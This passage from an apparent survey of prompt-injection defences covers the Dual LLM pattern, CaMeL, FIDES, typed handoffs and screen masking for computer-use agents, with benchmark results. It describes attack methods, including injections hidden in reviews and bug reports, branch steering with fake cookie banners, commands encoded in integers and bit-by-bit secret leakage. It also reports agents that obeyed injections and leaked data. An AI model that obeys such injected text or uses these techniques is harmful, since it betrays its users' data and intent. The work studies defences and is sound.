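A WebMirage attacker needs full access to the model to compute the noise, so Han and colleagues used freely available models. The altered images still worked 81% to 94% of the time on closely related models, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models from other families. The 91.9% figure therefore measures the risk to agents built on open models and gives little indication of how well the attack would work on a closed commercial model.

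### Transcribing speech

Speech transcription is a much more common filter of the same kind. A speech recogniser turns the user's voice into text, and a language model responds to the text. If a user says "I'm fine" while crying, the model receives only the words. *VoiceBench* (2024) built two such systems from the recogniser Whisper and an ordinary language model to compare them with assistants that process sound directly. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), developers still use this design widely because it works with existing language models, even though it discards acoustic information.

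Several experiments suggest that the design could make jailbreaks harder, because models often refuse less reliably when a request is spoken than when it is written. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) tested the same kind of fictional-story jailbreak in both forms. Against GPT-4o Realtime, the jailbreak succeeded 44.42% of the time as text and 57.88% as speech on one set of requests, and 40.00% and 66.67% on another. Qwen2.5-Omni was slightly less vulnerable to speech than to text. *JALMBench* (2025) tested 12 models and found that audio attacks generally succeeded more often than text attacks, with clear exceptions.

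*VoiceAgentBench* (2025) compared how often complete systems refused harmful spoken requests. In English, a system that used Whisper to transcribe speech for the language model Qwen3 8B refused 55.97% of them, while KimiAudio 7B, which processes sound directly, refused 51.78%. In Indian languages, the rates were 46.47% and 2.67%. These systems use different language models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of transcription from differences in the models' safety training.

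Transcription should be most useful against attacks that depend on how something is said. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested ten open models that process sound directly. Plain harmful requests succeeded 7.1% of the time. When the researchers varied the accent, emotion, age, gender, speaking rate and language of each request, at least one version succeeded for 45.8% of the requests. Part of that increase comes from having more attempts. A transcript would remove most of these variations, though not the choice of language. It would not help against attacks that depend on the words, such as placing the request inside a story, which succeeded 37.6% of the time. Feng and colleagues did not test transcription as a defence.

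The distinction between a harmful user and a malicious outsider matters for speech too. When Zhang, Baroian and colleagues converted untrusted text into speech, prompt injections succeeded less often. On GPT-Audio-Mini, 27.3% of the injections worked as text but only 1.3% as speech. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the figures were 50.5% and 15.8%. Transcribing a stranger's voicemail does the reverse, and may make the model more likely to follow any command in it.

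Transcripts also contain errors that can hide harmful content. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that Whisper transcribed some categories of unsafe speech less accurately than others, and that in some cases a smaller version of Whisper made nearly three times as many errors as a larger one. *AudioGuard* (2026) notes that such errors can distort a harmful sentence or delete the words that reveal the harm. Its text checker became more accurate after training on sentences that had been turned into speech and transcribed back. *AudioGuard* also adds a separate checker for voices and harmful sounds, which a transcript doesn't capture.

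Speech recognisers can be attacked, as captioners can. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) discusses short sound clips that an attacker can place before almost any recording to make Whisper mistranscribe the speech or write nothing. If the assistant receives only the transcript, it cannot respond to the request when the transcript is empty. But if a safety checker reads the transcript while the assistant hears the original recording, the clip can hide a harmful request from the checker but not from the assistant.

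## Giving the deciding model only numbers and fixed choices

A caption or transcript is free text, so it can carry an attacker's command to the model that acts on it. A stricter filter lets one model read the untrusted content but pass on only a number, a yes or no, or an item from a fixed list. The acting model then never receives a sentence an attacker could have written. This design grew out of a simpler one, in which the acting model received almost no information from untrusted content.

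### The planner and the reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant's work between two large language models (LLMs). A planner, which he calls the privileged model, takes the user's request and chooses which tools to use. A reader, which he calls the quarantined model, processes untrusted content such as emails and web pages but has no tools. Willison assumes that an attacker could take over the reader at any moment.

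Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes material between the two. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

1. The planner asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
2. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the reader and stores the reader's answer as $VAR2.
3. The planner tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

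The planner works only with the names. An email containing "delete all messages" might spoil the summary, but the reader has no tool for deleting anything, and the planner never receives the sentence.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use. He also allowed one exception to the isolation. If the reader sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the planner may receive the category after software checks that it is one of the permitted ones.

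### CaMeL

The Dual LLM pattern protects the control flow (which actions run and in what order) but not the data flow (the values used in those actions). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to look up the address and send the document. But if an attacker has tampered with the notes, the reader may return the attacker's address, and the document will be sent to the attacker instead of Bob.

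Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues pointed out this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system, CaMeL, to fix it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains the system with a similar request, to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The planner writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the email, has the reader extract the address and sends the reminder.

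A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a security policy, which might allow messages to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others.

CaMeL stops almost every attack in AgentDojo. *Kairos* (2026) measured average attack success rates of 0.2% and 0.4% against it with two different models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 overview, describes the original evaluation as showing comparable task performance, but later tests found a much larger loss in performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. *AgentSys* (2026) also measured an attack success rate of 0% for CaMeL, with a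 utility of about 30%.

The policy checks seem to cause much of the loss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the checks on and off. It completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks with one model and 70.8% with another when the checks were off, but only 37.5% with either model when they were on. The checks stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but only five attacks had succeeded without them. Garby and colleagues explain that in about two thirds of their pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needs an action the planner's program would never contain. For example, a program that summarises recent transactions has no step for sending money. Keeping the planner away from untrusted text is enough to stop those attacks.

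Rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker much if the planner never reads it. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with a program that rewrote its injections based on which ones succeeded. The program had no information about which defence was in use. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with CaMeL, the median task required 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence.

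The protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent's planner never read it, but its program pasted the summary, including the instruction, into a request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels.

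### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that hides less from the planner. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and replaces only the untrusted pieces with variable names. In an inbox, for instance, the planner might receive the dates of the messages but not their contents. The planner can open a variable, but the whole conversation then counts as untrusted, and the policy can block later actions such as paying a bill.

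FIDES can also reveal a little of what a variable contains. The planner can send the reader a question and specify the type of answer, such as yes or no. The label records the source and the type, and FIDES ranks types by how much information they can hold. A yes or no ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. A policy could therefore let an untrusted yes or no influence an action while blocking untrusted free text.

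In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planner needs only a yes or no to decide what to do. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the date and time into a variable, which is passed to the calendar tool without the planner seeing its contents.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without policy checks carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks, while FIDES with the checks carried out none, after the researchers excluded three cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed:

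| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

When untrusted data was hidden, the checks usually stopped fewer tasks from being completed, because the planner's conversation stayed trusted for longer. Travel tasks were the exception. The policy already allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding the text helped little, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

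Utility also depends on the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared the FIDES policy with one that allows some actions even after the agent has read untrusted content, if the values they use come from acceptable sources. Both policies kept attack success below 1%, but utility was 33.2% with the FIDES policy and 62.5% with the other.

These results don't show how well restricted answers work. Costa and colleagues left such answers out of the evaluation because they considered them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

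### When the planner needs to know what the text says

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions solves it whatever the data contain. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is one example. A data-dependent task, such as the meeting request, requires different actions for different data. They classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 43.8% of its banking tasks as data-dependent.

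The right way to fix a bug depends heavily on data such as the bug report. On the code-hosting site GitHub, anyone can report a bug in a public project, so a report may contain a prompt injection. A planner that never receives any of the report's contents can't be hijacked by them, but it would have to guess both the problem and the solution, in a project that may have thousands of files.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, developed Willison's exception into a full defence for such tasks. The reader may return four types of data to the planner:

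- integers
- decimals
- yes/no values
- items from a list of text options that the developer has checked in advance

The reader can combine several of these values in one message, which Jacob and colleagues call a handoff. Software enforces the format, and developers set a small maximum length for any list. The reader may also fill variables that the planner can pass along without reading, as in the Dual LLM pattern.

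Restricting the content matters more than structuring it. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) collected 649 attacks that had worked against a single agent. When the content was converted into JSON, whose labelled fields can still hold free text, 14.18% of the attacks succeeded. When one agent read the content and a separate agent had the tools, only 0.31% succeeded, even without JSON.

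### Three experiments

Jacob and colleagues built an ordinary and a defended version of three agents.

The shopping agent searches a simulated store with about 1.2 million products for an item that matches a user's request. In a product review, the attacker claims that the item is an illegal substance and orders the agent to leave the page. In the defended version, the reader scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on how relevant it is. The planner receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. An attack counts as successful if the agent visits the page of a product it would normally have chosen but then chooses another.

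The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. Jacob and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of people and gave each person a one-week calendar. In the attack, the other person asks for the user's full calendar, including private descriptions of events. In the defended version, the reader turns the emails into a list of proposed one-hour slots, such as "Friday 15:00". The planner compares these slots with the user's calendar, and a separate model that never reads the incoming emails writes the reply.

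The bug-fixing agent worked on 180 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of problems in widely used Python projects. The attacker added a sentence to the bug report telling the agent to create an unrelated file. In the defended version, the reader studied the report and the code, then returned a bug category from a list of about 50, an estimate of how complex the fix would be, and a list of suspicious places in the code. For each place, it gave a file number, the first and last line, and a role such as "region suspected to contain the bug".

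A second model, which has not read the report, uses this handoff to write three possible plans. A judge that has read the report chooses the best plan but may return only that plan's number. The model that edits the code then receives the handoff and the chosen plan.

| Agent | Model | Utility without defence | Utility with defence | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
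| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence stopped every attack, but each experiment used only one fixed injection. The reason to think it would also stop others is its design, in which the planner doesn't receive the attacker's words in any form.

The first two agents' small gains in utility, three more successful purchases out of 500 and one more meeting out of 100, are probably due to chance. The bug-fixing agent, however, fixed 81 bugs instead of 123, about a third fewer.

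### Why only the bug-fixing agent lost ability

If someone emails "Friday at three would be lovely, I'm back from Lisbon by then", the calendar agent needs only the slot "Friday 15:00" to check for a conflict. The location and purpose of the meeting can go into the calendar through a variable that the planner doesn't read.

The shopping result is weaker evidence that numbers can replace text. The simulated store had no reviews, so Jacob and colleagues generated some with GPT-4o. The test scores a purchase by whether the product has the right features and price, and the planner can still read about those elsewhere on the page. An agent could therefore lose most of what the reviews say without scoring lower. A real shopper might care that several reviewers found a shoe too narrow, but couldn't learn that from a support score of 4.

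In bug fixing, the agent often needs the explanation itself. Suppose a user reports that a function returns an error when a customer has no orders, but should return an empty list. The handoff can identify the function, the lines and the category "uncaught exception", but it has no field for what the function should return. The planner may find the right place and then choose the wrong behaviour, such as returning zero. Jacob and colleagues also attribute the loss to the importance of natural-language context in these bugs.

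With the defence, GPT-5.2 fixed a slightly smaller share of bugs than Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much older model, did without one. Jacob and colleagues quote 48.0% for the older model, but the comparison is rough because they tested only part of the collection.

### How much an answer can carry

The amount of information in a restricted answer has a simple upper limit. If the reader can return k different answers, each answer carries at most

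log₂ k bits

where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The calendar has 7 days with 9 one-hour slots each, or 63 slots, so one slot carries at most log₂ 63 ≈ 6 bits. A score from 0 to 10 has 11 possible values, so two scores have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations and carry at most log₂ 121 ≈ 7 bits. For comparison, a single letter chosen from an alphabet of 26 carries up to 4.7 bits.

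Because even an attacker cannot make the reader send anything other than one of the 63 slots, a developer can test how the planner responds to each one. Testing every possible email would be impossible. The planner may respond differently to the same input, so the developer should repeat each test.

Lists increase the capacity quickly. An ordered list of ten slots, with repeats allowed, carries up to 10 × log₂ 63 ≈ 60 bits, enough for about twelve letters. If software removes repeats and sorts the list by time, the meeting times stay the same, but the order carries no information and ten slots carry only about 37 bits.

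The bug-fixing handoff holds much more. Suppose a project has 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each. Choosing a file takes about 11 bits, choosing one of eight roles takes 3, and giving the first and last lines takes up to 20, or about 34 bits in total. Five such locations, the bug category and the complexity estimate add up to nearly 180 bits, which is about 22 characters of ordinary text at 8 bits per character. The agent with the largest handoff lost the most ability, so the number of bits is a poor guide to usefulness. The handoff also needs fields for the facts the task requires.

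### Whether a number can hold an instruction

A score from 0 to 10 cannot represent an instruction, but integers in general can. Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer cannot, because an instruction needs some free text, but computers store all text as numbers. If A is 01, B is 02 and so on, the integer 19051404 spells "SEND". At 8 bits per character, a command of 50 characters fits in a single integer of about 120 digits. A decimal in the usual 64-bit format can also hold eight characters.

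Developers should therefore limit a number's range as well as its type. A review score should be between 0 and 10, a file number should match an existing file, and a line number should not exceed the length of the file. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent attackers from sending encoded text, but their definition of a permitted integer has no upper or lower limit.

An encoded command also does nothing unless the planner decodes it. If the planner receives 19051404 as a line number, nothing prompts it to turn the number into letters. Models did reconstruct hidden requests in the encoded jailbreaks described earlier, but the attacker wrote those prompts and could tell the model to decode them. An attacker who controls only a few numbers cannot add that instruction. Developers can help by labelling each field clearly and never asking the planner to look for hidden meaning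 in the values.

The user's own request can lead the planner to build a decoder. Garby and colleagues found an example when they ran CaMeL, without policy checks, on a task that required it to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner couldn't read the file, so it wrote a program that repeatedly took the next instruction from the file and called the matching tool. This gave the attacker control of the tools even though no untrusted text had reached the planner. Each choice in such a loop can come from a short, fixed list, but a long series of choices can amount to a whole program.

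Repeated attempts can also leak secrets. Garby and colleagues describe how an attacker could learn one bit of private data from whether CaMeL's policy blocks an attempt. Because CaMeL retries after a failure, the attacker could repeat this to recover the whole secret one bit at a time. They also criticise FIDES's idea of letting small values through, because someone reviewing a run cannot tell a harmless yes or no from one that leaks a secret. A system that limits the size of each answer therefore needs to limit the number of answers too.

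### False answers of the correct type

The main remaining attack is to make the reader give a false answer. A slot, score or line number can be valid and still be wrong, and the type-checking software can't detect this. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't prevent deception, which they treat as separate from prompt injection.

The harm a false answer can do depends on how the planner uses it. A false meeting time wastes an hour, but a false yes to "Has the manager approved this invoice?" could release a large payment, even though it carries only one bit. Willison describes a design in which a separate reader checks whether each file is an invoice from this month, and the system sends the matches to the accounts department. A malicious file can't change the recipient, but it can still get sent by making its reader misclassify it.

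The bug-fixing agent faces a more serious version of this problem. An attacker could report an imaginary fault in the code that checks passwords. The handoff would point to real lines of that code, categorize the fault as "incorrect conditional logic" and mark the lines as the suspected source of the bug. The planner might then change a working check in a way that lets intruders in. The experiment wouldn't have recorded this as a successful attack, because it checked only for the unrelated file requested in the injection.

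Combining answers from several sources reduces the damage. Suppose five honest reviewers give a product 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10, so the median is 9. If a malicious review replaces the 10 with a 0, the median falls only to 8. Taking the median is similar to voting among separately read passages, and it fails in the same way when the attacker writes most of the reviews. A bug report usually has one author, so there are no other answers to combine.

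CaMeL has the same weakness when the user delegates a decision to a document. If the user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a file and an attacker has replaced the file, the account number and amount have the correct types, but the attacker chose them. According to Garby and colleagues, their own system and CaMeL both failed on a case like this, and CaMeL's designers excluded it from the attacks they set out to stop. A policy can refuse every payment based on a file, but that also blocks real bills. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work from screens. In that setting, a false answer can also send the program down a harmful branch that the planner has already written, which is called branch steering.

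The defence also covers only the text that goes through the reader. The shopping planner still reads product descriptions directly, so a dishonest seller could put an injection there. The bug-fixing planner reads the project's code, including any instructions an attacker has added to the comments.

### Designing the list of answers

Someone has to decide in advance what the reader may output. Jacob and colleagues set aside 52 bugs for developing their bug-fixing agent and tested considerably before settling on its handoff. They suggest automating this work in future. A model could propose the fields and their options, but it should do so before reading any untrusted content, because an attacker who can influence the options could add an instruction as one of them.

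A list that is too short forces the reader to give wrong answers. The calendar's 63 slots can't represent a meeting at 15:30, a meeting that lasts 90 minutes or "any time next month". With an option such as "none of these", the planner can at least detect that something is missing and check with the user. A longer list covers more cases, but someone has to check each option and test the planner's response to it.

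Designing the questions and permitted answers is most worthwhile for a narrow task that an agent repeats many times. A company that schedules thousands of meetings can design one form and use it for all of them. A general assistant might book a flight, compare insurance policies and reply to a landlord in the same afternoon, and each task would need its own form.

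## Hiding untrusted parts of the screen from computer-use agents

A planner can avoid reading untrusted text when that text arrives separately, such as in the result of a tool that fetches an email. But a computer-use agent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, receives trusted and untrusted content in the same screenshot. A screenshot of a shopping page may include the shop's own buttons, customer reviews and a third party's advertisement, with no reliable indication in the pixels of who wrote each one.

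*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with Bob, who runs an online store and tells his agent to copy a customer review, word for word, into a product's Description field. The page shows the review, an advertisement, and a form with a Title field and a Description field. The review includes an instruction to paste the review into the Title field instead, and an agent that obeys will overwrite the product's name.

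The advertisement can cause the same damage without containing an instruction. A computer-use agent first decides what to do, such as typing the review into the Description field, and then works out where on the screen to click, a stage Choudhary and colleagues call grounding. A misleading advertisement might leave the decision unchanged but cause the agent to click the Title field instead, so a defence has to protect both stages.

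Clicks are also hard to restrict with rules. A tool named "send email" always does the same thing, so a developer can write a rule about who may receive the messages. A click at a given point might open a menu or delete a project, depending on what is under the pointer.

### Defences that leave the screen whole

Many defences give the agent the full screenshot and try to recognise or resist any attack in it. AdaptiveVPI, the test collection in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), shows how badly this approach can fail. Its attack pages add an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a request to sign in again, to screenshots of ten real websites. The pop-up's button leads to a fake login page, a permission request or a malicious download. The button's target address appears only in the page's code, so the screenshot contains nothing openly harmful.

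The benchmark covers detectors that scan the page, guards that compare each proposed action with the user's task, and warnings or examples added to the agent's prompt. It includes no defence that hides untrusted content from the planner. When the attacker adapted the pop-ups to each defence, the attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on average, both for agents that saw only screenshots and for agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields.

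This average overstates what adapting the attack achieved. The agents used a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the original pop-ups already succeeded about 90% of the time without any defence. Most defences barely lowered that rate, so the attacker had little to gain by adapting. The result for SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, is more informative. SnapGuard reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks on screenshot-only agents to 24.3%, but the adapted attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time. Retraining another detector on the attack pages stopped the fixed attacks completely, but the detector then flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other.

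### CaMeL-CUA: planning without seeing the screen

CaMeL-CUA, from Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), takes the opposite approach and never shows the planner the screen. It would handle Bob's request as follows:

1. The planner receives only the request and writes a complete program, including a branch for each situation it expects.
2. When the program needs information from the screen, a separate reader model supplies it. The reader can summarise the screen, find a named element or check whether the screen matches a description.
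3. Ordinary software uses the reader's answers to choose between the branches, and then clicks or types.

The program might check that the product form is open, have the reader extract the review, find the Description field and type the text there. As in CaMeL, the instruction in the review cannot add a step to the finished program.

The planner never sees the screen, so its program has to cover the different screens that might appear. The average CaMeL-CUA program had 41.1 function calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches for the text-based tasks in AgentDojo. Roughly half of a program was fallbacks that a given run did not use.

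Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-CUA keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications. This figure allows five attempts at each task. CaMeL-CUA completed 62 of 109 tasks within five attempts, but only 31 (28.4%) on the first. A user would have to recognise which attempt had worked, and some mistakes, such as sending a message to the wrong person, can't be undone before the next attempt.

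Performance depended mainly on the planner. On 60 tasks, the five-attempt success rate varied only from 65.0% to 68.3% when the model that looked at the screen was changed. Better planners may therefore narrow the gap without a change in design.

### Branch steering

A planner that can't see the screen has to guess what obstacles might appear. Many websites show a cookie banner, so a typical program includes a step that looks for one and clicks its button. Foerster and colleagues exploited this step with an advertisement drawn to look like a cookie banner. The reader classified the ad as a banner, the program followed the branch for closing it, and the click took the agent to the attacker's website.

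They named this attack branch steering. The attacker adds no instruction and no action to the program, only a false answer from the reader.

Foerster and colleagues tried two checks on the reader's answers. One compared the screenshot with the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code. This caught simple advertisements because the DOM marked them as such, but missed more flexible ones whose code the attacker could disguise as a cookie banner. The other check used a second vision model, which struggled to reject fake banners without also rejecting legitimate pages. An advertisement with carefully computed noise also got past it.

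Choudhary and colleagues found a related attack that doesn't change the branch. They asked CaMeL-CUA to upvote a particular forum post. The attacker added a fake moderator notice saying that the voting buttons had moved and giving new coordinates. In four of five runs, the reader returned the position of the downvote button on another post, so the click landed there even though the program had correctly requested the upvote button. In Bob's case, the same kind of error would put the review in the Title field.

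*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) introduced COBRA, a defence that keeps the program written in advance but attaches limits to each branch. The branch that closes a cookie banner might be allowed to contact only the shop's own website, much as Google's Chrome limits which sites its agent can read. COBRA can't tell from a click alone what it will do, so it checks the web request that the click produces. If the user has approved a list of the site's operations, called a sitemap, COBRA can also check which operation the request performs and what values it contains. For Bob, it could reject any request that changes the product's title.

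Zingrillo and colleagues also built STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks that includes bank transfers and changes to medication doses. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a plain planner and reader. None succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the plain design's performance on harmless tasks. However, the researchers built the tests around COBRA's components and counted an attack as successful only if it violated the limits in force at that point. This result shows that COBRA enforces its limits well, but not that the planner always chooses the right limits.

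COBRA's results on an older benchmark, WASP, depended on sitemaps, which list each site's operations. Without them, COBRA could restrict only which websites the agent contacted, and 14 of 19 attacks succeeded because the harmful request went to the same site as the legitimate one. With sitemaps, all 19 failed. Website owners may not want to publish sitemaps, and someone has to keep them up to date. An automatic crawler produced sitemaps that contained every necessary operation for 18 of 25 tasks.

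COBRA can't judge the meaning of a comment or check a price that appears on the screen but not in the web request. It still depends on planning without seeing the screen. On 361 desktop tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it served as both planner and reader in COBRA.

### Untrusted Content Masking

A planner could respond to the page as it changes if it received only the trusted parts. This is the idea behind masking, which covers parts of a screen or page with labelled placeholders before a model sees it. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, assume that the website's owner marks the elements that outsiders can influence. On Bob's page, their system (UCM) would work as follows:

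1. Software replaces the review and the advertisement with placeholders, such as "id: review:1". The form's labels and buttons remain visible.
2. The planner looks at the masked page and chooses its next action in the usual way.
3. If it needs information from a placeholder, it sends the reader the placeholder's identifier, a question and the type of answer it wants.
4. The reader may return only a yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a fixed list.

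The planner never receives the instruction to use the Title field. It also chooses where to click using the masked page, so the advertisement's image cannot mislead it.

UCM has trouble with the rest of Bob's request, however, because a review doesn't fit any of the permitted types. The planner reports that it can't finish the task, and the system then lets the reader return free text if Bob approves it first. Bob asked for a word-for-word copy, so the text includes the malicious sentence, and if he approves it, the planner will read that sentence.

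Nikolić and colleagues tested UCM with three models on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. Half of the tasks required information from untrusted content. The agents performed about as well with masking as without it, but the median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because masking removed clutter. On the code-hosting site GitLab, the agents could not complete four of 41 types of task with typed answers alone, because those tasks required names, email addresses or file contents. The agents recovered their full performance when a user could approve free text.

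The attacks in WASP no longer worked against recent models, so the researchers strengthened them. They wrote tasks that forced the agent to read the malicious text, and they had another model revise the attacks that failed. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the new attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with UCM. But the other model revised the attacks against an undefended agent, so it was not looking for weaknesses in UCM. The attacks also tried to give the agent new instructions, the kind of attack that typed answers stop best.

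### Secure-CUA: a small program for each action

Secure-CUA, the system that Choudhary and colleagues propose, can copy the review without showing it to the planner or interrupting Bob:

1. A browser extension covers the review and the advertisement with numbered placeholders. Each one shows the type of content and its approximate length, but none of its words.
2. The planner writes a short program that obtains the text in placeholder 7 and types it into the Description field.
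3. The reader returns the review. Software stores the text and gives the program only a reference to it.
4. Another model, which receives only the masked screen, finds the Description field.
5. Software types the review there and masks it again, so the planner can't read it in the next screenshot.

The program fixes the question and how the answer will be used before the reader sees any untrusted text. The review can therefore supply the words to type but can't change where they go. A program can also contain a choice, such as publishing a review if its rating is at least three stars and hiding it otherwise. An attacker who controls the rating can influence that choice but can't add a third option.

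CaMeL-CUA writes one program for the whole task, whereas Secure-CUA writes a new one for each action. If an unexpected dialogue box appears, Secure-CUA's planner can account for it in the next program.

Choudhary and colleagues compared the systems on 400 tasks from WebArena, a collection of working copies of websites, running each task five times with each of three models. On average, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks, the unprotected agent 55.12% and CaMeL-CUA 13.17%. The average loss from using Secure-CUA was small, but the effect varied widely between models and websites. In one case, Claude Opus 5 lost 13.4 percentage points, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 20.4 points on the shop administration site. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the unprotected agent, or roughly seven minutes per task.

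This comparison measured only utility, because none of the pages contained an attack. The argument that Secure-CUA is secure depends on its design and on the assumption that all untrusted content is labeled correctly. The researchers wrote those labels by hand, using 18 rules for the forum and 123 for the shop administration site. The figure for CaMeL-CUA may also be unfairly low, because that system used the older GPT-5 as its planner throughout.

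In Secure-CUA, 47.6% of the questions to the reader asked for free text. A design that allows only typed answers would need user involvement or another method in many of those cases. Secure-CUA can avoid this when the planner needs to move the text but not interpret it.

### SA-CUA: masked until shown to be trusted

UCM and Secure-CUA show everything on a page except what a rule identifies as untrusted. SA-CUA, the system described in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026), instead masks all page and document content by default and uncovers an element only when a rule identifies it as trusted. It uses the accessibility tree, the description of the screen that an operating system provides for tools such as screen readers, so it also covers desktop programs.

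SA-CUA is also stricter about the reader's answers. The planner requests a particular type of value, such as a date or an email address, but it can't read the value or use it in an action with consequences, such as typing, until the system has checked it against a trusted source.

Suppose a user asks for the Python package that prints coloured text, and the reader finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. The planner can supply the expected name from its own knowledge, without using the post. Ordinary software then compares the two names, and the planner can use the name from the post only if they match. An attacker can make this check fail but can't get a different package approved by arguing for it in the post. Other trusted sources include the user's request, an address book and selected websites.

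Bob's review would apparently fail this test because SA-CUA doesn't let actions use free text from the reader, and no trusted source contains the words of a customer's review. Secure-CUA can perform the task because Bob's request determines where the text should go, regardless of what the text contains.

Seip and colleagues adapted 65 tasks from RedTeamCUA, a benchmark in which an agent looks for instructions in a forum, a shared file or a chat. In these tasks, the attacker claims that the agent must first do something harmful, such as deleting a file. The researchers also wrote 78 tasks in which the attacker substitutes a plausible value, such as an email address that closely resembles a colleague's. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks completed with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner.

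| Test | Unprotected agent | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks based on RedTeamCUA, with attacks | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Tasks with substituted values, with attacks | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| OSWorld, without attacks | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Tasks from Nikolić and colleagues, without attacks | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

When the agent had no protection, the attack succeeded in at least one of three runs on 46.2% of tasks in the first test and 43.6% in the second. No attack succeeded against CaMeL-CUA or SA-CUA.

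SA-CUA did well on the RedTeamCUA tasks partly because they gave it information it could check. The researchers replaced requests that were too vague with more specific ones and treated GitHub as a trusted reference for some values, although anyone can publish there. They had not adapted the harmless tasks in the last two rows this way, and SA-CUA completed little more than half as many of those as the unprotected agent did. Many of them required the agent to act on information it couldn't verify. In a separate comparison using GPT-5.6-Luna, SA-CUA used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, even after accounting for the reuse of repeated prompts.

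Seip and colleagues also tried ten of their harder attacks on stronger models that had the usual safeguards in place. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, each time sending a confidential sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. However, the attacks were not adapted to either model.

### Whether typed answers are enough

Nikolić and colleagues argue that UCM protects the control flow by design, because typed answers can't contain an instruction such as "navigate to evil.com". Seip and colleagues reply that a single bit can be enough to make the planner take a harmful branch.

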